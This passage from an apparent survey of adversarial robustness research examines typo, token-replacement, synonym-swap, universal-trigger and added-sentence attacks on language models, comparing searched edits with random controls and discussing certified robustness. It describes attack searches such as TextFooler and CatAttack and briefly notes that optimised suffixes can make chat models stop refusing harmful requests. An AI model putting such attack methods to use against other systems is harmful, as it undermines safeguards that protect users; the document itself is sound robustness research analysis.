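| Vicuna-33B | MMLU | 59.2 | 57.9 | 51.4 |
| Vicuna-33B | Average | 49.8 | 49.2 | 40.1 |

On average, the chosen typos lowered Mistral-7B's score by 11.9 percentage points and the random ones by 2.6. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different MMLU scores for Mistral-7B, which would make the first figure 12.4.) Vicuna-33B's score fell by 9.7 points with the chosen typos and 0.6 with the random ones, even though Gan and colleagues reused the typos chosen for Mistral-7B instead of running the search on Vicuna-33B. So the two models share at least some weak points. A search on Vicuna-33B itself would probably have lowered its score further.

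The ratio for Vicuna-33B, about 16 to 1, isn't very reliable, because the random losses are net changes in accuracy and typos can also turn wrong answers into right ones. A third model, Gemma-7B, did slightly better on GSM8K with four random typos than with none, 40.3% against 39.9%. On a test of 1,319 questions, that is a gain of about five answers. But the typos could have spoiled 50 correct answers and corrected 55 wrong ones, for a total of 105 changes. The flip rate under random typos may therefore be well above 0.6%, and the paper doesn't report it.

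The gap between chosen and random typos develops steadily as the damage accumulates. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 38.6% with one chosen typo, 35.4% with two, 27.1% with four and 19.2% with eight. One chosen typo lowered accuracy slightly more (5.1 points) than four random ones (4.5 points). The loss per chosen typo averaged about four points up to the fourth and two points after that. The decline looks gradual because accuracy is averaged over more than a thousand questions, each of which the model answers either right or wrong.

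Extra spaces were the most common typo the search chose, and nearly half of the words it edited were nouns. In the maths problems, it often edited words such as "many", "each" and "total". Gan and colleagues suggest that repeated spaces are rare in training text, which would leave models poorly prepared for them. If so, part of the gap between chosen and random edits comes from the type of typo rather than its position in the question. The control matches the number of typos but not the mix of types. A second control, with the search's own mix of typos placed at random, would have separated the effect of type from that of position.

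Gan and colleagues also tested two closed models on the typos chosen to damage Mistral-7B, with 100 questions per test. With eight typos, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72% to 58% for ChatGPT and from 88% to 81% for GPT-4. The experiment can't support their conclusion that typos have a negligible influence on a model with human-like comprehension, because nobody searched for typos that damage GPT-4. It shows only that GPT-4 mostly doesn't share Mistral-7B's weak points. GPT-4 still lost seven points, more than Mistral-7B lost from four random typos.

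### Replaced tokens at the same positions

A stricter control matches the positions of the edits as well as their number. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, used this control on six small models, four sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and two versions of Qwen2.5 (2024). They took 300 Wikipedia passages and picked 5% or 30% of the token positions at random. At each position, a HotFlip-style search used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, ran the model on each, and kept the one that raised the loss most, if any did. For the control, they put a random token from the model's vocabulary at every position the search had changed, so the two edited texts differ only in the tokens at those positions.

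The loss here is the negative log-likelihood, which is the average, over all tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For the smallest GPT-2, it was 3.92 on clean text. At the 5% rate, it rose to 5.38 with chosen tokens and 4.81 with random ones. At the 30% rate, it rose to 11.03 with chosen tokens and 8.52 with random ones. Spreading the probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.82, so the model did worse than blind guessing with chosen tokens at the 30% rate.

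Chosen tokens raised the loss more than random ones for all six models, by 0.53 to 0.65 at the 5% rate and by 1.19 to 2.51 at 30%. For GPT-2, the rise from the clean loss with chosen tokens was only about 1.6 times the rise with random tokens at 5%, and 1.5 times at 30%. The corresponding ratio for the typos in Mistral-7B was 4.6, but it is based on accuracy rather than loss, so the comparison is loose. Still, there are good reasons to expect a smaller gap here.

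Chan and colleagues' search was much more restricted than Gan and colleagues'. It could make replacements only at randomly drawn positions, including some where no replacement would matter much, while Gan and colleagues' search could put all four typos in the words that mattered most.

Random tokens are also far more destructive than random typos. A reader can recover "France" from "Frnace", but not from an unrelated word or a fragment of computer code. With 30% of the tokens replaced, little of the passage's meaning survives, so even the best search can do less further damage. The same limit appeared in the translation experiments when every word was edited. For French, replacements chosen using the gradient left a BLEU score of 4.3 and random replacements left 7.0, while a similar system scored 42.5 on clean text. When two neighbouring letters were swapped in each German word, random swaps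 did slightly more damage than chosen ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues found a clear advantage for the search when they gave it a narrower goal, such as removing one particular word from the translation and leaving the rest intact, which random edits rarely do.

The choice of measure probably narrows the gap further. Chan and colleagues seem to compute the loss on the edited text itself, so it includes the loss on each replacement token as well as the effect on later predictions. If the model gives a random token a one-in-a-million chance, that token alone has a loss of 13.8. If 5% of the tokens are like this, they raise the average loss by about 0.5, more than half of the rise that random tokens caused. A random token is nearly always improbable in its context, so much of this increase appears in both versions of the text.

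The second measure avoids this problem by comparing the model's continuations of the clean and edited passages. It divides the edit distance between the two continuations by the length of the longer one. For GPT-2, the result was 0.25 for chosen tokens and 0.18 for random ones at the 5% edit rate, and 0.64 and 0.57 at 30%. The ratio of chosen to random falls from about 1.4 to 1.1 as the random edits become more destructive. None of these changes is a flip, because the edits alter the meaning of the passage and a good model should often produce a different continuation.

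In a side experiment, Chan and colleagues varied the length of the shortlist for GPT-2 at the 30% rate. With a shortlist of one, where the search tries only the gradient's top-ranked candidate, the loss was 8.91, barely above the 8.52 for random tokens. However, the search may also have made fewer edits in this setting, because it skips any that fail to raise the loss. With a shortlist of 100, the loss reached 11.65. So most of the search's advantage over random tokens came from running the model on many candidates, and the gradient was mainly useful for choosing which candidates to try.

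### Repeats on newer models

Mistral-7B and Vicuna-33B date from 2023 and solved fewer than half of the GSM8K problems even without typos, so their results are mainly of historical interest. More recent studies repeat parts of the comparison on newer models, but none of those discussed here tests a frontier model with both edits chosen by a search and the same number of random edits.

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, used the gradient to choose which words to edit, but inserted a random letter or digit into each. The task was to name a word from its definition, and they kept only definitions that the model answered correctly without typos. One typo in the most important word lowered accuracy less in larger versions of Gemma 2: from 100% to 86% with 2 billion parameters, 93% with 9 billion and 95%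 with 27 billion. They did not test typos in randomly chosen words, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the choice of word. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, searched for damaging character edits to the inputs of Jev, a 2026 model that returns decisions with probabilities instead of text. The edits flipped 24.1% of its correct decisions, compared with an error rate of 0.17% when they sent the unedited inputs again, but the study had no matched control with random edits.

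The closest recent repeat of this comparison is in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B from 2026, on maths problems that contained an added, irrelevant sentence. Swapping neighbouring letters in the part of the problem needed for the solution lowered accuracy by 21.0 points. Making the same kind of swaps at the same rate in an irrelevant passage of equal length lowered it by 2.5 points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

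In this experiment, placing typos according to the relevance of the text, without any search, produced a gap of 18.5 points. Gan and colleagues found smaller gaps between random and chosen typos on GSM8K, of 12.1 points for Mistral-7B and 11.0 for Vicuna-33B. A search for influential words may therefore often just be finding the part of the question that contains the information. Random typos do less harm partly because many fall on words the model doesn't need.

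But some of the 21 points may not reflect mistakes. In a related analysis of 237 answers that had been correct on clean text, Zhu and colleagues found that 77% became wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Swapping the digits of 18 gives 81, which changes the problem, and a model that solves the new problem correctly is still marked wrong. By the strict definition, this isn't a flip, because the edit changed the correct answer. The 33% for other words is still high, so changed numbers can't explain all of the damage.

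Zhu and colleagues made purely random typos, altering one character in a tenth of the words, or four to five typos in a 45-word problem. On GSM8K, a later version of Mistral-7B fell from 39.7% to 27.6% with neighbouring-key typos and to 20.1% with swapped letters. In Gan and colleagues' earlier control, four random typos lowered the score by only 4.5 points. Zhu and colleagues' random typos did about as much damage as Gan and colleagues' chosen ones. However, the two studies used different versions of the model and different kinds of typo. Gan and colleagues' list includes extra spaces and doubled letters, while swaps can scramble a number.

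The phrase "four random typos" leaves the distribution of edits unspecified. *perturber* (2026), a software service that provides 68 standard text changes, points out that studies write their own code for the same kind of noise, and that small differences make their results hard to compare. A matched control avoids this problem only if the chosen and random edits are tested in the same experiment. If the two losses come from different papers, the gap between them could be almost any size.

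Only random edits have been well studied on frontier models. Keyboard slips in a tenth of the words lowered the average score of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, from 90.8% to 81.5% across Zhu and colleagues' four tests. *Brittlebench* (2026) also found that commercial frontier models lose accuracy when prompts change slightly. Chosen typos could do much more damage than random ones, or about the same amount.

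### Distance from the true worst case

Both matched experiments give a lower bound on the worst damage, but neither shows how tight that bound is. Mistral-7B answered 27.1% of the GSM8K problems correctly after the search added four typos, so its robust accuracy against four such typos is at most 27.1% and could be close to zero. The search covered only the most influential words, tried a random sample of possible typos in those words and never reconsidered an earlier typo. It also chose every typo using its stand-in goal, so it could have missed typos that would have produced a wrong answer.

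Chan and colleagues' search did not reach the highest possible loss. They used a shortlist of 50 tokens to save computing time, although the loss was still rising when the shortlist grew from 50 to 100. Letting the search choose the positions would probably have raised the loss further. A passage of 128 tokens has roughly 10³⁸ variants that differ in exactly six tokens, and a search that tries 50 candidates at each of six positions runs the model on about 300 of them. The near-perfect agreement between search and exhaustive testing on small classifiers is weak evidence that the search works well here, because that agreement was for a single edit.

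The averages also don't show how damaging edits are distributed across questions. If four random typos spoil 3% of a model's correct answers, there could be a few questions that almost any typos would spoil, or many questions that each have a small share of damaging typo sets. In the first case, searching for damaging typos would work almost no better than choosing them at random. The large gap between chosen and random typos for Mistral-7B rules that out, so many of its correct answers must have survived most random sets of four typos but failed on the chosen set. The experiment doesn't show whether the damaging sets made up a tenth of the possible sets for such a question or a millionth. Running the model on a thousand random sets of typos for each question would distinguish those two cases.

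## Synonym swaps and whether the meaning survives

The number of character edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Turning "film" into "movie" takes five edits, while turning "not" into "now" takes one. Researchers who study synonyms therefore define a text's neighbourhood as all the texts that replace some of its words with others that mean the same. They agree on the size of a typo, but disagree about whether a synonym swap is a small edit at all. For one model and one set of film reviews, a search for synonym swaps could flip 87% of the model's correct answers under a loose definition of "the same" and 11% under a strict one.

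### Searching for harmful synonyms

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) built an early search of this kind, which needs only the model's output probabilities. It finds candidates using word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and opposites far apart. The search picks a word at random, takes up to eight of its nearest neighbours, keeps the four that best fit the sentence according to a language model, and chooses the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability. It makes 60 edited versions of the text this way, then repeatedly combines pairs of the more successful versions and adds further swaps. This genetic algorithm can find combinations that a search making one swap after another would miss.

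On IMDB film reviews, the search flipped 97% of the answers that a recurrent network (an older design that reads a text word by word) had got right, changing 14.7% of the words on average. For example, the network's label for a review with the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot" went from negative to positive after the search changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters".

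Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced a faster search called TextFooler. It works through the text one word at a time:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this effect, leaving out function words such as "the".
2. For the highest-ranked word, list up to 50 words with nearby vectors and keep those that are the same part of speech.
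3. Try each candidate in the sentence, and discard it if a separate program rates the new sentence as too different from the old one.
4. If any remaining candidate flips the label, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stop. Otherwise, keep the swap that lowers the model's confidence most and move to the next word.

The table gives the results for BERT as percentages. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, and Yelp contains customer reviews. In SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The search could change only the second sentence.

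| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Accuracy after, words picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 68.3 |
| IMDB | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | not tested |
| Yelp | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | not tested |
| AG-News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 80.8 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 59.2 |

These figures are old, since BERT dates from 2018, but the last column is still useful. It comes from a control that edited the same share of words but picked them at random. On MR, the control lowered accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 74.5 for the full search. However, it still used the most damaging synonym for each word. Random synonyms would presumably have done less harm, so the gap between chosen and fully random swaps is probably wider than the table shows.

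The edits are also larger than the word "synonym" implies. TextFooler replaced about nine words in an average AG-News item of 43 words. A reader may accept each swap on its own but find that all nine together change the meaning.

### What human judges thought of the swaps

Both groups asked people to check the edited texts. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of Alzantot and colleagues' edited reviews, and 92.3% of their labels matched the original ones. Jin and colleagues' judges gave the original and edited versions the same label 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. They also rated how similar the two versions were on a scale from 0 to 1, with averages of 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI.

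In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked judges whether edits preserved a text's meaning, rather than whether the two versions were "similar", because sentences that share most of their words look similar even when they mean different things. Judges answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the paper proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's 2.70. A grammar checker found added errors in 38% of the edited texts. Judges could tell edited sentences from real ones 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

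Some of the examples are hard to defend as preserving meaning. One MR sentence praised the makers of a film for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT switched its label from positive to negative, as many human readers would.

Morris and colleagues then reran TextFooler with stricter filters. They used human ratings to set much higher thresholds for word and sentence similarity, and they rejected any swap that added a grammatical error. The table compares the two versions. A search succeeds if it turns a correct answer from the model into a wrong one.

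| Dataset | Meaning score, original filters | Meaning score, strict filters | Success, original filters (%) | Success, strict filters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1 | 14.8 |

(MultiNLI is the same task as SNLI with more varied texts.)

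Filtering out grammar errors, the most visible fault in the examples, made little difference to the success rate. Removing the grammar checker raised success on MR only from 10.6% to 11.6%, while removing the threshold for word similarity raised it to 52.9%. Most of the original success therefore depended on swaps between words that were not very close in meaning.

A strict filter lowers the success rate on MR in two ways. It removes bad edits, but it also rejects good synonyms, which leaves the search fewer words to work with. The drop in success therefore doesn't show that seven in eight of the original flips were invalid. In a related comparison on MR, the share of words changed fell from 18.9% to 11.1%. To separate the two effects, judges would have to rate every original flip individually, because average scores don't show which flips were valid.

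A weak search probably doesn't explain the low success rate. When Morris and colleagues applied the same strict filters to the genetic search, it queried the model over 160 times as often but raised success on MR only from 10.6% to 12.0%. Some of the remaining flips come from swaps that barely change the meaning. BERT labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films".

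### Same meaning or same answer

The two sets of judges may both be right, because they answered different questions. An edit can change what a review says without changing whether the reviewer liked the film. The definition of a flip disqualifies an edit only if the edit changes the correct answer, and Morris and colleagues did not ask their judges for labels.

Jin and colleagues give an example in which a mild swap changes the correct answer. The first sentence is "a kid with red hat is running" and the second is "a kid is running". The second follows from the first, so the correct label is entailment. If "girl" replaces "kid" in the second sentence, the correct label becomes neutral, because the kid in the red hat might be a boy. The same swap would rarely matter in a film review. A model that changes its answer from entailment to neutral has reasoned correctly, but the search still records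 a success. Replacing "kid" with "person" would not have changed the correct label, since every kid is a person.

A synonym swap can also keep the meaning but change the correct answer. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing "why" to "wherefore" when the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. So no list of synonyms is safe for every task, and similarity of meaning is only a proxy for what the experiment needs, which is that the correct answer stays the same.

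On SNLI, judges gave TextFooler's edited sentences a different label from the originals in 15% of cases. If the correct answer really had changed in all of these cases, and BERT's new answer was right each time, BERT's accuracy after the search would be about 17% instead of 4%. Most of the changes in BERT's answers therefore still count as errors if the test is whether people give the same answer, but it is unclear how many do if the test is whether people agree that the meaning is unchanged.

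### Proving every combination safe

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) fixed the list of allowed swaps in advance, then proved a result that covered all of them. They based each word's list on the original text, limited it to eight substitutes, and allowed one swap per word. Alzantot and colleagues' search, by contrast, looked for new candidates after each swap, so a word could drift through several near-synonyms to something quite different.

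The neighbourhood is then exact, but far too large to test. Take the sentence "The film has a clever plot and strong acting from everyone involved", and suppose that six of its words ("film", "clever", "plot", "strong", "acting" and "involved") have eight substitutes each. Each of the six has nine options, counting the original word, so there are

$$9^6 = 531{,}441$$

versions of a twelve-word sentence. A second sentence like it would raise the total to about 280 billion. For IMDB reviews, the median is 10³¹. A computer that tested a million versions a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years for one such review.

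Jia and colleagues used interval bounds, which work much better for synonym swaps than for character edits because each position has at most nine possible words. They also trained the network to keep these bounds narrow, which it did partly by rearranging its word vectors so that interchangeable words fit in a small box.

For a convolutional network trained this way, the certificates covered 74.2% of IMDB reviews, and the genetic search left accuracy at 75.0%. The true robust accuracy must lie between those two figures, even though nobody could test the whole neighbourhood directly. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took more than three hours. The training lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%.

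The same experiment included a model trained with four randomly reworded copies of each review added to the data. The search reduced its accuracy to 35.2%, compared with 7.9% for an ordinary model and 75.0% for the certified one. Training on typical rewordings helped against the worst ones, but much less than training on the worst-case bound.

The substitution lists may include words that are not synonyms. Jia and colleagues took their substitutes from Alzantot and colleagues' method, whose edits later scored 2.70 out of 5 for preserving meaning, although keeping the lists fixed probably removed some of the drift. Small changes in meaning add up quickly. When Jia and colleagues grouped each word with its neighbours, and those with their neighbours in turn, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Somewhere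 along the chain from "good" to "terrible", the correct label for a review must change or become unclear, even though the method treats each word and the next as near-synonyms.

If a synonym list includes swaps that change a text's meaning, a search for swaps that flip the model's answer looks more successful than it is, because some of the flips it counts are correct responses to the new meaning. A certificate proves that the answer stays the same under every swap on the list, so it still holds for the real synonyms. But it also proves that the model keeps its old answer on texts whose meaning has changed. If the list includes "kid" and "girl" as synonyms, for example, a certified model would be provably wrong on a text where that swap changes the correct answer. If the list is too short, the certificate doesn't cover some rewordings that people use. Jia and colleagues' lists, for instance,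 allow no added words, deleted words or changes of word order.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) improved on the earlier figures with a different method, certifying 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. It also found that interval bounds were too loose to certify anything for BERT because they widen exponentially with depth. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applied interval bounds to synonym swaps in recurrent networks. In two of three runs, one kind of further training left one network giving every document the same label, which made it robust only trivially.

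### Regions with few sentences in them

Without using word lists, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, turned each sentence into a vector with an existing language model and trained a small classifier on the vectors. The classifier could act as a filter in front of a chatbot, recognising medical queries or questions such as "Are you a robot?" that need a carefully controlled reply. They then used a verifier, a program that searches for a proof, to try to show that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in a region around a sentence's vector.

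A region contains infinitely many vectors, and hardly any of them correspond to a sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. When they drew very small cubes around the known sentences, the verifier succeeded on up to 99.60% of the cubes. That high rate can mean very little, because a cube that small may contain no sentence except the one at its centre. Cubes ten times as wide contained up to 48% of a large set of new, machine-made rewordings, but the verifier succeeded on at most about 5% of these cubes.

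Regions drawn around examples of rewording worked better. Casadio and colleagues made several edited versions of each sentence and took the smallest box that held all their vectors. Boxes built from word-level edits contained up to 47.67% of the new rewordings, and with suitable training the verifier could prove up to 83% of the boxes for medical queries. In the final system, the verified regions contained 70.6% of the reworded medical queries and 21.65% of the reworded robot questions, and the proofs don't cover the rest. The rewordings came from the same kinds of automatic edits used to build the boxes, so coverage of questions that people write themselves could be lower.

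A region can also contain sentences that don't belong there. Casadio and colleagues found a known sentence from the opposite class in at most 0.09% of the regions, which is reassuring, but they could check only the sentences they had.

Two annotators checked the rewordings in 290 pairs of original and edited sentences. Each judged that the large majority of edits kept the correct label, but they often disagreed about which ones. Their agreement score was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect, though this may overstate the disagreement because such scores can be low when nearly all the ratings are the same. One original was a question about whether a computer's ability to feel emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human". The edit changed this to "make it a machine or a person", which turned a question about the chatbot into one about computers. Both annotators rated the two versions as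 close in meaning, but both said the label had changed.

### Reworded benchmarks

The dispute has carried over to current chat models, and researchers now use language models to write the synonyms. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B reword three benchmarks. One version of each question replaced words with synonyms, and another kept the words but changed the grammar, for example from active to passive. They then tested 23 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025 and including Llama 3.3 70B, on the reworded questions. They did not search for damaging versions, so this is closer to an average-case measurement, with a single draw per question.

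Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by an average of 7.72 percentage points, while changing the grammar lowered it by 1.64. On SQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a passage, scores for word overlap with the correct answer fell by 3.38 points with synonyms and 2.72 with grammar changes. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract knowledge of language.

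Their sample question suggests another explanation for part of the loss. The question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". In the reworded version, the correct option is "Ladder of necessities", and one wrong option, "Expectancy-value", has become "Anticipation-benefit", although the rewording model's instructions were to leave technical terms alone. A psychology student might hesitate over the new version too, because replacing each word in a theory's name with a synonym loses information.

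The effect of model size fits this explanation. On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy from synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between the loss and the logarithm of model size. Larger models have learned more technical terms, so replacing those terms lowers their accuracy more. Some of the smallest models were also close to guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. On SQuAD, where the rewording had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, the correlation was −0.47, so larger models tended to lose less.

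Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the reworded questions. A simple check would be to give both versions to people who know the subject. If their scores also fell by seven or eight points, the rewording made the questions harder, and the drop in the models' scores would be little evidence of how sensitive the models are to a change that preserves meaning.

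## Added tokens and sentences found by search

Adding text to a question seems a safer way to preserve its meaning than replacing words, because every word of the original stays in place. But most additions are large when measured in character edits. Adding "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." to the end of a maths problem takes 54 insertions, including the space before it. A person solving the problem would ignore the sentence. In one well-known experiment, three sentences of this kind seemed to triple a reasoning model's error rate, but much of that increase may come from how the researchers counted errors.

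For additions, the neighbourhood of a text is every text made by adding up to a certain number of tokens before or after it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion ways to add three tokens at the front. Randomized smoothing can certify some models against a limited number of added tokens, but most of the evidence comes from searches.

### One string for many texts

The searches for typos and synonyms looked for a different edit for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single string that would push a model toward a chosen answer on any text. If *u* is the string, *x* a text, *ỹ* the answer the search aims for and *J* the model's loss on that answer, the search tries to find

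$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[J(\tilde{y},\, u + x)\big]$$

where *u* + *x* is the text with the string in front. The formula mixes a worst case with an average: it picks the most damaging string, but judges each string by its average effect over many texts. A search that could pick a separate string for each text would do at least as much damage, so a universal trigger gives a lower bound on the usual worst case.

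The search is coordinate-wise, which means that it changes one token of the string at a time:

1. Put a neutral string, such as "the the the", in front of a batch of texts.
2. At one position in the string, use HotFlip's gradient estimate, averaged over the batch, to shortlist replacement tokens.
3. Run the model with each shortlisted token and keep the few strings that work best.
4. Move to the next position, and go through the string repeatedly until it stops improving.

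With three positions and 50,000 options for each, there are 150,000 single-token changes to consider, instead of 125 trillion combinations. Like Charmer, the search can miss changes that work only in combination, but keeping several strings at each step makes this less likely.

One of the models was a small film-review classifier of a design older than the transformer. Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using words that express a sentiment, such as "amazing". The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", and putting these three words in front of positive reviews lowered the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Putting "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of negative reviews lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. A single word lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%.

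The effect was even larger on SNLI, where the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to below 1%. This happened in three models, including one that the search had never used. But "nobody" can look like a negation, so a reader might reasonably decide that the second sentence no longer follows. Adding "championship" had almost the same effect without negating anything, though it might suggest a detail that the first sentence doesn't support. Some of these changes may therefore not be flips in the strict sense.

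The search was much less effective on pairs that already contradicted each other. The most harmful words it found for them lowered accuracy by an average of 8 to 19 points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues attribute the pattern to biases in the training data that led the models to associate particular words with particular labels.

If they are right, the damaging inputs are not isolated cases. Adding "nobody" moved the predictions for almost every entailment pair in the same direction, and each of the five most damaging words for these pairs brought accuracy below 2%. Many more such words could be further down the list. If so, even a word chosen at random might reduce accuracy considerably.

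### Which words a prefix can produce

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked how many different next words a short prefix could make a model produce. They borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control. For a text *x*₀, the reachable set contains every token that some prefix *u* of at most *k* tokens can turn into the model's most probable next token:

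$$R^k(x_0) = \{\, y : y = \arg\max_{t}\, p(t \mid u + x_0)\ \text{for some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k \,\}$$

They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. For each passage and target token, they tried prefixes of increasing length, up to ten tokens, using a coordinate-wise search for prefixes of four tokens or more. The share of targets they could reach depended heavily on how they chose the targets:

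- The true next token in the passage was reachable in over 97% of 5,000 cases, for all three models.
- The 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability were reachable at least 85% of the time, again for all three models. This test used 25 passages.
- Targets drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, from the likeliest token to the least likely, were reachable in 46.43% of cases for Falcon-7B.

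In the third test, a token's rank had little to do with how long a prefix it needed to become the most likely. For some of the least likely tokens, a prefix of four tokens or fewer was enough. So a small addition can make a model produce a token even if its probability on the original text was very low.

All three percentages are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some prefixes that work. High reachability is less surprising given how many prefixes are possible. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prefixes and only 65,536 possible outputs. If the model assigned each prefix a random output token, single-token prefixes would already reach about 63% of the vocabulary, and two-token prefixes would reach practically all of it. Falcon-7B's 46% could mean that the model is much less erratic than this, or just that the search missed many prefixes that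 work.

Most changes in output caused by an added prefix aren't faults, because the prefix changes the context. A model that follows instructions well can produce almost any word if the prefix contains an instruction to produce it. Reachability, meaning whether some prefix can make the model produce a given word, is therefore partly a measure of how useful the model is. Optimised suffixes have also changed whether chat models refuse harmful requests, and that change is clearly unwanted.

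The percentages for Falcon and Llama are a poor guide to what a ten-token prefix could do to a current model, because the three models date from 2023 and the experiment covered only the next token. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, a case that Bhargava and colleagues left for later work. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider field and treats changes to the input as one of several ways to steer a model, along with changes to its weights and its internal activity.

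### Outputs that no prefix can produce

Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs cannot be reached. Their self-attention control theorem covers a single attention layer, which outputs vectors rather than words.

For each token, attention takes a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, including any that someone has added. The theorem's argument, for token *i* of the original text, goes roughly like this:

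1. Without the prefix, the layer produces some vector for token *i*. Split it into a part that points along the desired output and a part at right angles to it. Let *b<sub>i</sub>* be the length of the part at right angles.
2. To produce the desired output exactly, the added tokens have to cancel that part.
3. The weights of the original tokens add up to *g<sub>i</sub>*, so the amount to cancel is *g<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>*.
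4. Each added token contributes a vector of length at most *σ<sub>v</sub>M<sub>u</sub>*, with a weight of at most *e<sup>α</sup>*. Together, *k* added tokens can cancel at most *k* times the product of these two limits.

The desired output is therefore impossible if, for any token *i*,

$$b_i > k\,\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{\alpha}\,\sigma_v M_u}{g_i}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{\text{key}}\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}$$

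Here *M<sub>u</sub>* and *M<sub>x</sub>* are the lengths of the longest added vector and the longest original vector. The three *σ* terms are the norms of the layer's weight matrices, and *d*<sub>key</sub> is the number of dimensions in which the layer compares tokens.

Suppose that *e<sup>α</sup>* is 2, *σ<sub>v</sub>M<sub>u</sub>* is 1, *g<sub>i</sub>* is 30 and *b<sub>i</sub>* is 0.5. Each added token can then cancel about 0.067, so seven tokens cannot produce the desired output, but eight might. A longer original text is usually harder to override because it has a larger *g<sub>i</sub>*.

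The bound quickly becomes useless as *α* grows, because *α* is in an exponent. If *α* were 10 and the other numbers stayed the same, each added token could cancel up to 734, and the theorem would rule out almost nothing. Extending it to a whole model would also require combining bounds across dozens of layers, the step that makes most certificates for transformers too loose to use. The searches give a lower bound on what whole models can produce, while the theorem gives an upper bound for only one layer, so together they don't bracket the reachable set of any model.

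### A sentence about cats

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for ordinary sentences that make models fail at maths. In their method, CatAttack, GPT-4o proposed an addition to a problem, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve the result, and a third model checked the answer. If the answer was right, GPT-4o revised the addition and tried again, for up to 20 rounds. They used DeepSeek V3 in place of the real target, DeepSeek R1, which costs more to run because it reasons at length before answering.

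V3 correctly solved 1,618 of 2,000 problems without any added text. The search then got a wrong answer on 574 of them, or 35%. Some of these failures probably had nothing to do with the added text, because 20 rounds of search give V3 up to 20 chances to make an ordinary mistake. If V3 had a 2% chance of error on every attempt, regardless of the addition, it would fail at least once on about 33% of the problems. Real errors tend to cluster on the harder problems, which would lower that figure.

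R1 got 114 of the 574 modified problems wrong, or about 20%. Rajeev and colleagues checked these 114 by hand and found that only 60% still meant the same as the original problem, and that R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves about 55 valid failures, or roughly 10% of the problems passed on from V3. R1 might have failed on some of these even without the added text.

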